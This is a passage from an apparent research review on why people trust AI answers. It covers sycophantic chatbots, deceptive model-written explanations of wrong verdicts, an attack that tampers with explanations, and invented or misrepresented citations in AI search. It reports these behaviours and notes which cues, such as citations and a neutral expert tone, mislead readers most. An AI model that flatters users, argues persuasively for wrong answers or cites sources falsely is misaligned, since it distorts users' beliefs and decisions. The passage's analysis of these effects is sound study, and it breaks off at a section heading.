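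Evidence from another chatbot also suggests that users' ratings can reward harmful answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, or lead users to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

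People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the researchers could seldom see whether harm followed. They also tested a reward model trained with Anthropic's usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It sometimes preferred the riskier of two answers, so broadening the instructions for raters may not remove the problem.

### Whether people trust flattery more

Users can give an answer a thumbs-up without trusting it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured trust directly in experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Others imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

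People who got the affirming version rated their trust in the AI's ability 6% to 8% higher and their trust in its integrity 6% to 9% higher. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again. In the discussions of real conflicts, they became about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often mistakenly described the affirming AI as "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment, people who thought the adviser more objective were also more strongly influenced by its affirmation.

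In that experiment, the researchers showed everyone the same replies but told some people that a human had written them. People trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. As with Li and Yin's charts, a difference in reported trust poorly predicted how much people's judgements would change.

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in trust could therefore come from disliking criticism as much as from liking flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide some evidence that it comes from disliking criticism. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One had its default behaviour, one had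 instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and two had instructions to flatter, one mildly and the other strongly.

People rated their trust in the accurate version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the default. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the default on trust, respect or satisfaction. The default was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on a test where 50% would be neutral. A company may not gain any trust by adding more flattery, but it could lose some by removing what is already there.

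People did not trust the strongly flattering version significantly less than the default, although it was less reliable in a separate test. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the strongly flattering version ended up right only 9% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 82% for the accurate version. People had little chance to notice the problem, because they discussed matters of opinion, which had no correct answers. For the same reason, the study can't show that anyone prefers wrong answers to right ones. The instructions may also have made the accurate version sound colder, so its tone could explain part of the gap.

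Heavy flattery can put people off. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read AI replies to personal and workplace conflicts, with the replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. They generally found the AI warmest when it was supportive but balanced, and in most conditions they found it less warm when it flattered them more. A company that wanted to gain trust this way would do better with moderate agreement, which users are also less likely to recognise as flattery.

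The effects can last beyond a single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. By the end of a three-week study, people using a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, a majority chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice. High ratings from these users would therefore be weak evidence that the advice was good.

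## Persuasive explanations of wrong answers by language models

Wen and colleagues found that language models can learn to defend wrong answers as a side effect of training. Anyone can also ask a model to argue for a wrong answer, and researchers do this to measure how much a written explanation raises people's trust in that answer. They can compare the explained wrong answer with the same answer alone to see what the explanation adds, or with an explained right answer to see whether people can tell the two apart.

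### False verdicts on news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans judge 20 news headlines each. People rated a headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on it, and could then revise their rating. Some verdicts were wrong, and people learned only at the end that some had been deceptive. About half the participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw a short explanation that GPT-3 had written to support it.

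The researchers generated several explanations for each headline, picked the most relevant and least repetitive, and checked them for accuracy, so the experiment tested GPT-3's better explanations. The averages below come from adding up the terms in the published statistical model.

| | Right verdict | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
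| Belief in true headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

After correct verdicts, people rated true headlines about two points higher than false ones. Wrong verdicts almost removed this difference. When wrong verdicts came with explanations, people believed false headlines slightly more than true ones.

Most of the increase in belief in false headlines came from the wrong verdict itself, which raised belief by 0.71 points compared with a right one. Explaining the wrong verdict raised it by another 0.25 points. The published effect of the explanation is 0.32 points (p = 0.009) because it also includes the 0.07 points by which explanations of right verdicts lowered belief.

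The paper's figures for true headlines, −1.72 for the wrong verdict and −0.72 for the explanation, measure how much each effect differs from the effect on false headlines, not the total change in belief. Adding the effects on false headlines (0.71 and 0.32) shows that the wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points and the explanation lowered it by 0.40. The results are still statistically significant, but the effects are smaller than the paper's text suggests.

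The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations change people's minds more often than honest ones. The evidence is that deceptive explanations moved ratings further, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones, in a comparison the researchers had not planned. But they also had more room to move ratings. The reported averages suggest that people started at about 2 on false headlines, so an honest explanation could lower the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by up to three.

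Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements instead of headlines. Wrong verdicts influenced them even more, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points, but explanations had no detectable further effect. Perhaps people had no opinion about most of the trivia and accepted the verdict, as many did with the AI fact-checker in Sergeeva and colleagues' study. People judging headlines had some sense of what was plausible, which an explanation could help to overcome.

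### Arguments that don't follow

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its claims are true. Suppose a false headline says that a city's tap water is unsafe. One explanation is that last week's tests found lead above the legal limit, and that water above the limit is unsafe. This explanation is valid even if nobody ran any tests. Another explanation, that the city's pipes are 60 years old, may be true but is invalid because old pipes can carry safe water.

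Danry and colleagues sorted GPT-3's explanations into valid and invalid ones. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less convincing than valid ones on the researchers' measure (p = 0.02). In their model, the average rating was about 2.6 after a valid deceptive argument and 2.35 after an invalid one. A wrong verdict with no explanation averaged 2.39, almost the same as the invalid argument. People apparently ignored the bad argument but still believed the verdict. For true headlines, validity made no detectable difference.

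There were only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid arguments were about different headlines. Some of the difference may have come from the headlines themselves.

The researchers recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, though they did not test whether this helps. Such teaching would work best against careless deception. Someone who wanted to mislead people could discard the invalid arguments and keep the valid ones that rest on false premises, which readers could catch only by checking the facts. Newer models make fewer logical mistakes than GPT-3, so invalid logic is probably a less useful warning sign now than it was in this experiment.

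### Reflection, trust and knowledge

People who stop to question their first answer are usually better at telling true news from false. Danry and colleagues measured this habit with three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The habit gave people almost no protection against wrong verdicts that came with explanations. In their statistical model, someone who scored one standard deviation above average rated false headlines 0.05 points lower and true headlines 0.01 points higher. Three puzzles are a crude test, so the study might have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

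Wrong verdicts had more influence on people who reported more trust in the AI, and explanations did not make this difference larger. People answered the trust questions after seeing the headlines, so trust may have made them accept the verdicts, or finding the verdicts convincing may have led them to report more trust.

The paper also warns that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more easily fooled by explanations of false headlines. It bases this on an effect of 0.18 points (p = 0.02), but other terms in the statistical model offset that effect. With all the terms included, people who rated their knowledge higher believed the explained false headlines slightly less than others did, by about 0.05 points. This advantage was smaller than the one they had when the verdicts were right. People also rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so an explanation may have made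 some of them feel better informed than they were.

### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, consider an attacker who can't change an AI's answer but can change how the AI explains it, for instance by tampering with the software that passes the text to the user. The attacker wants people to trust the answer when it is wrong.

The experiment had 205 participants from a US university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation by Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The explanations varied in form of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and the researchers filtered out the least convincing. Participants rated their trust in each from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

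Fan and colleagues define the *trust miscalibration gap* as average trust in wrong answers with manipulated explanations minus average trust in right answers with ordinary ones:

Δ*T* = *T*(wrong) − *T*(right)

A gap of zero means that people trust wrong answers as much as right ones, although the name makes zero sound good. Someone who gave every wrong answer a 1 and every right answer a 7 would have a gap of −6.

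The paper's main result is that trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These averages include only the ratings for which participants chose the explanation as their main reason, about 65% of the total. One problem with this comparison is that participants chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong can rate it 1 and choose their own knowledge as the reason, which excludes the rating. Among ratings based on participants' own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

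The near-tie therefore arises partly because the comparison leaves out cases in which people could tell right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't leave out all of them, because anyone who noticed a weak argument could choose the explanation as their reason and remain in the comparison. Across all the ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones (roughly 4.8 compared with 4.4). Right answers also came disproportionately from subjects in which people were bad at telling the two apart, and weighting the six subjects equally increases the difference to about 0.45 points.

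Even so, the difference is small on a scale where individual ratings typically varied by almost two points. People were not very good at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they were better at it than the main result suggests. They were also not especially trusting, since an average of 4.4 is just above the middle of the scale.

Three quarters of the AI's answers were wrong, so it did no better than guessing among four options. People should have trusted it very little if they had known this, but nobody told them which answers were wrong. Their trust fell by only about 0.2 points over the 40 questions. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that people need feedback to recognise a bad assistant.

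The experiment can't show how much trust the manipulation produced. It compared wrong answers with right ones, so the answers differed in correctness as well as in the purpose of their explanations, and no participant saw an answer without an explanation. Participants also reported only how much they trusted each answer and never had to choose one themselves, so the study did not measure reliance.

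### Difficulty and subject

The averages conceal large differences between questions. In the table below, a positive gap means that people trusted wrong answers more than right ones.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
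| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

On easy questions, people clearly trusted right answers more. On medium and hard ones, they mostly couldn't tell the difference. (A language model, GPT-4o, had rated the difficulty, so a question it considered easy may not have been easy for every participant.)

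Fan and colleagues think that wrong answers are more persuasive in "fact-driven" subjects, where an explanation can sound authoritative, than in subjects where people can follow the reasoning. But history is full of facts, and it was among the subjects where people were most suspicious of wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that people knew more history than medicine. The researchers also analysed difficulty and subject separately, so harder questions may explain some of the differences between subjects.

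People who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones should have trusted both equally, so ignorance alone can't explain why wrong answers in medicine and business scored higher. Perhaps a model can write a neater argument when it is free to invent evidence than when it has to describe the facts, or perhaps the questions with wrong answers differed in some other way. The statistical tests also treated each person's 40 ratings as if they came from 40 different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

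### When people can't check the answer

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024), a study at the University of Cologne, included the comparison that Fan and colleagues left out. Its 162 participants each did eight tasks in which it is hard to tell a right answer from a wrong one, even after seeing it. They read some data and predicted whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. They then saw a computer system's prediction and could change their own.

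The system guessed at random and was right half the time. For about half the participants, a simple program added an explanation, such as the percentage of people with similar health records who had a low risk of stroke. The figures were real, but they had nothing to do with how the system made its predictions. The explanations also left out how many records they were based on.

When the system disagreed with someone's first prediction, an explanation multiplied the odds that they would switch by 2.18. If 40% of people would have switched without an explanation, for example, about 59% would switch with one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 4.56. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final predictions, said that they trusted the system more, and were more willing to let it do the remaining work alone.

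The effect seemed to depend on how sure people were initially. Those with no confidence in their first prediction switched about 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one. The most confident seldom switched in either case. The biggest change was among people who were fairly confident, fewer than a quarter of whom switched without an explanation and more than half with one. This would fit Danry's results, where explanations helped to overcome people's views about headlines but added nothing when they judged trivia. However, the differences between Sadeghi's confidence levels were not statistically significant.

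Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations affect trust most when people can't assess the answer. Their experiment can't confirm this, because all its tasks were hard. Fan found that people are worse at spotting wrong answers on harder questions, but didn't show that explanations are the cause. Testing the idea properly would require an experiment with both easy and hard tasks, each with and without explanations.

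Sadeghi's study also shows harm less clearly than it shows trust. If people were guessing, switching to another guess would not have made them less accurate on average. But they had no good reason to trust a random system or to feel more confident after listening to it.

### Why an expert manner does better than flattery

In Fan's experiment, explanations that cited sources or statistics earned more trust than plain ones in nearly every subject. A neutral tone generally did better than flattery or emotional support, especially in technical subjects.

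An expert manner probably persuades people because they defer to authority, especially when they lack the knowledge or energy to weigh the argument itself. Sources and figures suggest somebody has checked the claim, and that the reader could check it too. Few readers do, so the effect may not depend on whether the source exists or the link works. A compliment gives readers no reason to think the answer is right, and it may make them suspicious by revealing an attempt to win them over.

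This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side in a conflict. In Fan's experiment, though, people had given no opinion for the AI to agree with. The flattery was praise attached to the answer to an exam question, which is much easier to recognise as flattery.

The evidence about particular combinations is weaker. Fan and colleagues ranked 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout by their trust gaps. Six of the ten highest were neutral in tone, not nearly all of them as the paper says, and so were six of the ten lowest. Each combination had an average of about 45 ratings for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. If each score compared only those ratings, it would typically be off by about half a point by chance. The highest score would then have been close to 1 even if all 126 combinations worked equally well,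 and the actual highest was 0.91.

Equations and proofs appeared in all ten of the lowest-ranked combinations and in five of the ten highest. The researchers used them only for questions in mathematics and logic, so these combinations probably had the fewest ratings, and scores based on little data tend to fall at both extremes. The general preference for citations and a neutral tone may well be real, but the ranking is not good evidence for it or for any one best way to mislead people.

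### Who was more vulnerable

Fan and colleagues list people with strong initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but these people also distinguished most clearly between right and wrong answers.

| Attitude to AI beforehand | Number of ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly trusted it | 185 | 4.61 | 5.78 | −1.17 |
| Somewhat trusted it | 3,168 | 4.80 | 5.12 | −0.32 |
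| Neutral | 2,606 | 4.33 | 4.67 | −0.34 |
| Somewhat distrusted it | 1,409 | 3.86 | 4.40 | −0.54 |
| Strongly distrusted it | 171 | 3.65 | 3.60 | +0.05 |

The contradiction arises because "vulnerable" can mean either trusting wrong answers a lot or failing to trust them less than right ones. The researchers measured the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers, and by that measure people who strongly trusted AI were the *least* vulnerable. They were not the most vulnerable in the first sense either, since people who somewhat trusted AI gave wrong answers higher ratings than they did. But their 185 ratings came from only about five people, too few to generalize from. The group that strongly distrusted AI was just as small. Its members gave right and wrong answers about the same low ratings, so their distrust did not help them tell the two apart.

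The paper also describes people with more education as more resistant to misleading explanations, but trust in wrong answers was nearly the same at every level of education. It averaged 4.37 among people whose highest qualification was from high school, 4.38 among those with a bachelor's or master's degree, and 4.34 among those with a doctorate or professional degree. The gap between trust in right and wrong answers was wider for graduates because they trusted right answers more.

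Trust did not vary with age in a simple way. The gap between trust in right and wrong answers was smallest among people aged 18 to 24 (4.63 for right answers and 4.49 for wrong ones) and largest among those over 64, of whom there were only five. But people aged 55 to 64 gave the highest average ratings to both wrong answers (4.75) and right ones (5.32), so it would be misleading to call older people more sceptical.

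Researchers have not settled which users are most at risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that researchers have proposed inexperience, overconfidence, mental workload and trust as causes, but that the evidence is inconsistent.

### Tests with doctors

Most of these participants were not experts and had little to lose by being wrong. Experiments with doctors show that expertise reduces the problem but does not prevent it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%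 among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions caused large errors even without explanations, as the verdicts on headlines did.

Explanations don't reliably help doctors resist bad advice from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not solve the problem. It also cites a finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

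The most detailed recent test is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, first alone. They then saw the model's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and gave a final answer.

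The model helped physicians overall. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the abandoned answers matter more for safety. When the model was wrong, apparent support from a citation was closely linked to whether physicians kept their own answer.

| Situation | No passage seemed to support the model | At least one passage did |
|---|---|---|
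| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, so the percentages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The cause is less certain because the researchers did not control which citations seemed supportive. Physicians judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have judged the evidence for it more generously. Doubts about their own answer could therefore have led physicians both to see support in a passage and to change their minds.

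The study also had no version without citations, and the physicians got a second look at every question, which might have helped by itself. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely concern the same topic, and with no passages. This would show whether apparent support makes doctors defer to a wrong answer, or whether they see support because they are already inclined to defer.

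## Real and invented citations in AI search

Chanda and colleagues' study of physicians could not show whether citations cause people to defer to wrong answers. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) got around this problem by randomly assigning citations to people, using AI Overviews, the short AI-written answers that appear with Google's search results.

Many people see AI search answers. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that Google showed them in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. When Li and Aral ran thousands of real searches in late 2024, about half of the health searches produced an AI answer.

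### One text, six presentations

The researchers collected Google's answers to nine questions. Five were about disputed policies, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four were about everyday concerns, such as how often adults need vaccines. In spring 2024, 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US adult population read all nine answers. The wording was the same for everyone, but each person saw one of six presentations:

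- Plain AI search: the answer alone, with a statement that AI had written it.
- Ordinary search: the answer in the format of Google's extracts from web pages, with a statement that AI had not written it.
- Links: the AI answer with clickable sources.
- Confidence highlighting: the AI answer with some claims in green, meaning that Google had found similar content online, or in orange, meaning that it had found conflicting content or none.
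- Ratings: the AI answer with the percentage of users who had supposedly found such information helpful.
- Google's text: the AI answer, after an introduction adapted from Google's own account of how its AI search works.

People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, from 1 to 7. The trust score was the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. People also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

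| Change | Trust (points) | Willingness to share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search instead of plain AI search | +0.04 (uncertain) | +0.14 |
| Links added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One link made invalid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting added | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange only, instead of orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Ratings added, good and bad together | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
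| Bad rating instead of a good one | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Google's text added | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

The effect of links is small. A rise of 0.09 points is equivalent to one person in 11 rating the answer a full point higher. The main analysis treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In a stricter test, the researchers reshuffled people among the groups 500 times, and chance alone produced a difference this large 3% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing. Links probably raise trust, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests.

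### What happened when a link was bad

To test whether invalid links affected trust, the researchers replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken link (five questions) or a link to an irrelevant page (two questions). Trust hardly changed. The true drop could be as large as 0.05 points, about half the increase from adding links, but is unlikely to be much larger. The result for irrelevant pages is much less certain because it rests on only two questions.

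The paper concludes that links raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated (made up by the AI). The experiment supports the narrower claim that one bad link does not noticeably reduce the trust links bring. It can't show how people would react if every link were bad.

Google's own answer about fighting inflation contained a worse error. It recommended measures against *deflation*, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. The researchers left this answer out of the comparison between valid and invalid links because it had no valid version. But when they analyzed each question separately, inflation was one of only three topics on which adding links significantly raised trust.

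Links therefore seem to work as a trust cue, a visible feature that people take as a sign of reliability, often without checking it. This trust would survive if the links stopped working, so it is unwarranted under the causal condition.

### How many people look

Li and Aral counted all clicks on each page, including those made to answer the questions, but did not record how many people opened a link. People shown links made 0.33 more clicks per page than people without them and stayed about six seconds longer. If every extra click opened a link, these people opened about one link for every three answers. People spent the most time on the first answer, but a bad link there did not significantly lower their trust in it.

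Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured checking more directly in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw random pages from other people's questions. Trust averaged 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

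The citations appeared only as numbers in brackets, and people had to hover over one to see its web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and about 42% of the people shown citations hovered over at least one. Hovering was a weak check, because a web address does not show whether the page supports the claim.

In the study's statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13. Few people could have noticed the difference, because random and relevant citations looked the same until someone checked. When people did check random citations, their trust in those answers still averaged 7.6, and checking did not lower trust in later answers. The few answers that people checked can explain only a small part of the gap, so perhaps the people who got random citations happened to be less trusting.

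People who do look at a source may use other shortcuts. Technion's *Who says that's true?*, which summarizes a study of conversations with a chatbot, reports that participants were often satisfied with a familiar website name. Almost none asked the chatbot for evidence or asked why it had chosen its sources.

### Votes for answers with more citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems and could vote for the better one. In about 12,000 votes, people tended to prefer the answer with more citations. The researchers then had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with votes as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, where zero would mean no relationship.

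These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may also be better in other ways. But if users were checking the sources, irrelevant citations should have done much worse than supporting ones.

Experts seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar website where researchers compared answers to scientific questions and clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyses 12,249 of these comparisons. For each standard deviation increase in how many more citations one answer had than the other, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. Drawing on a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a separate set of 169 comparisons, experts also marked down answers whose citations did not match their reference lists.

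A developer who trains a model on votes like those in Search Arena will reward it for adding citations, almost regardless of whether they support its claims. Votes from experts with time to read the sources would be a better training signal, but they cost more and are harder to collect.

### How often AI search cites wrongly

AI search citations often misrepresent their sources, so trusting them without checking can do harm. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from specialist online forums to ten AI search models from five companies. Of the 761,495 citations they could compare with the cited pages, 30.6% distorted the source, usually by attributing to it a claim it did not contain. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. In addition, 27.1% of citations, some of them also counted as distortions, pointed to an unsuitable kind of source,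 such as a personal blog for a medical question.

Models that cited fewer unsuitable sources tended to distort more of the sources they cited. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and distorted 42.3% of its sources, while Claude Haiku cited unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time and distorted 12.3%. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers contained at least one citation with a serious flaw.

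A language model judged all of this. It agreed well with human judges on samples of 200 items for each measure, but it could assess only the text that the researchers' software extracted. If the software missed the relevant part of a page, the model could have counted an accurate citation as a distortion.

A chatbot's answer may not reveal that its citations are unreliable. When Seo and colleagues asked ten models about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations distorted their source. Someone who asked whether two medicines were safe together could get the right answer from either kind of system, but would have much less reason to trust the next answer from the one with poor citations.

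Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten AI systems and found that 5% to 18% did not open, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and a few may have been real pages. More citations did not mean more reliable ones. The worst system, a version of Google's Gemini that writes long research reports, gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% were apparently invented.

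Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether links work and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. But a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Fixing only the dead links would leave these errors, which are harder for users to spot because finding them requires reading the page.

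None of these measurements covers the newest models. But better models may not choose better sources, because Seo and colleagues found that larger and smaller models from the same company performed similarly. They think this is because the models share a search system.

### Showing uncertainty costs trust

Highlighting lowered trust in the AI answers by 0.16 points on average, and Li and Aral conclude that showing an AI's confidence makes people trust it less whether that confidence is high or low. Their own figures don't support the part about high confidence. Nobody saw green highlighting alone. People saw either both colours or only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange. If each version appeared about half the time, the effect of showing both colours was roughly:

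−0.16 + (0.34 ÷ 2) = +0.01

Almost all of the drop therefore came from answers with only orange. By the same calculation, sharing rose slightly for answers with both colours and fell substantially for answers with only orange.

The drop may also have been deserved. The researchers had put orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, so a careful reader should have trusted those answers less. (The colours came from the researchers' own checks, and did not measure how confident the AI was.)

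This still gives a company that wants trust a reason to hide uncertainty, because a search engine that marks its doubtful claims will look worse than a competitor that gives the same answer unmarked. A less obvious option is to also highlight undisputed claims in green, which seems to cancel out the effect of the orange highlighting.

### Invented ratings and Google's own account

The experiment assigned ratings at random, regardless of the answer's quality, with good ratings from 65% to 95% and bad ones from 5% to 35%. People still trusted an answer 0.21 points less with a bad rating than with a good one. The effects of good and bad ratings largely cancelled out when the researchers combined them. If each appeared about half the time, a good rating raised trust by roughly 0.12 points compared with no rating, about as much as links did. Trusting an answer more because of its good rating is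 an example of social proof, the tendency to take other people's approval as evidence, which fraudsters also exploit.

Google's text made no difference to trust on average. In it, Google said that basing answers on high-quality web results significantly reduces errors, but also listed weaknesses such as bias and misinterpretation, which may have offset the reassurance. People who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading the text, but this could easily be chance because the researchers looked at many subgroups.

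The findings about who is most vulnerable to links need similar caution. Links had more effect on people without a college degree and on Democrats. The paper's conclusion also includes people with less experience of AI, but in its results the effect of links did not differ significantly by how often people used AI.

### People do not automatically trust AI more

In the sham AI experiments, people expected more of a task when they thought an AI was helping them. Here the AI label, if anything, had the opposite effect. People were 0.14 points more willing to share the same text when they thought it came from ordinary search. They also trusted it 0.04 points more, but a difference that large appeared by chance 27% of the time in the reshuffling test. The paper's claim that people trust AI search less is therefore well supported only for willingness to share.

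Americans consistently express distrust of AI search in surveys. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* reports on a 2026 YouGov survey in which the United States ranked last of 19 markets for trust in AI search. Americans' trust in AI search was more than 40 points lower than their trust in search engines. But people who distrust AI search in general can still be swayed by particular cues, such as links. In the experiment, adding links raised willingness to share by 0.12 points, nearly as much as the AI label had lowered it.

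Wary people can also lose their doubts quickly. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic or unfair answers from a chatbot. Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any.

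The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many people treated the session as a personal audit of the chatbot, and took its success on their trick questions as evidence that it was reliable. It also describes three "trust anchors" that led people to mistake competence for reliability: a professional tone, fast answers and the mere presence of citations. This account is plausible, but Tolsdorf and colleagues let people talk to the chatbot freely, so researchers would still have to vary tone, speed and citations separately to find out how much each contributed.

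### When the cues are honest

The same kinds of cue can help people if they carry real information. In Łajewska and Balog's *Trust Me on This* (2026), crowd workers saw two AI answers to a question, one deliberately worse, and chose which they trusted more. The worse answer either covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory instead of documents. The workers then chose again with truthful explanations added. These listed the passages behind the better answer, linked each of its claims to a source, or showed how well each answer covered the topic. Worse answers came with a plain warning, for instance that nobody could trace it to any source.

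The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Linking each claim to its source changed the most minds. But some workers said that sources were irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film.

Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result might not hold for other people. Even with the warnings, they failed to prefer the better answer 45% of the time, often because the worse one seemed clearer or more practical. The method also depends on a system that flags answers that have no source, and a company that wants users to trust its system more than they should has little reason to build one.

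## Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations: what helps users catch errors

A user who can't check an answer directly might still catch a mistake by reading how the AI arrived at it. Many language models now write a reasoning trace, text that works through the problem before the answer, and chatbots often show users the trace or a summary of it. But the trace could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces with other kinds of explanation and tested a possible remedy, an explanation that argues both for and against the answer.

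### Why a trace need not be faithful

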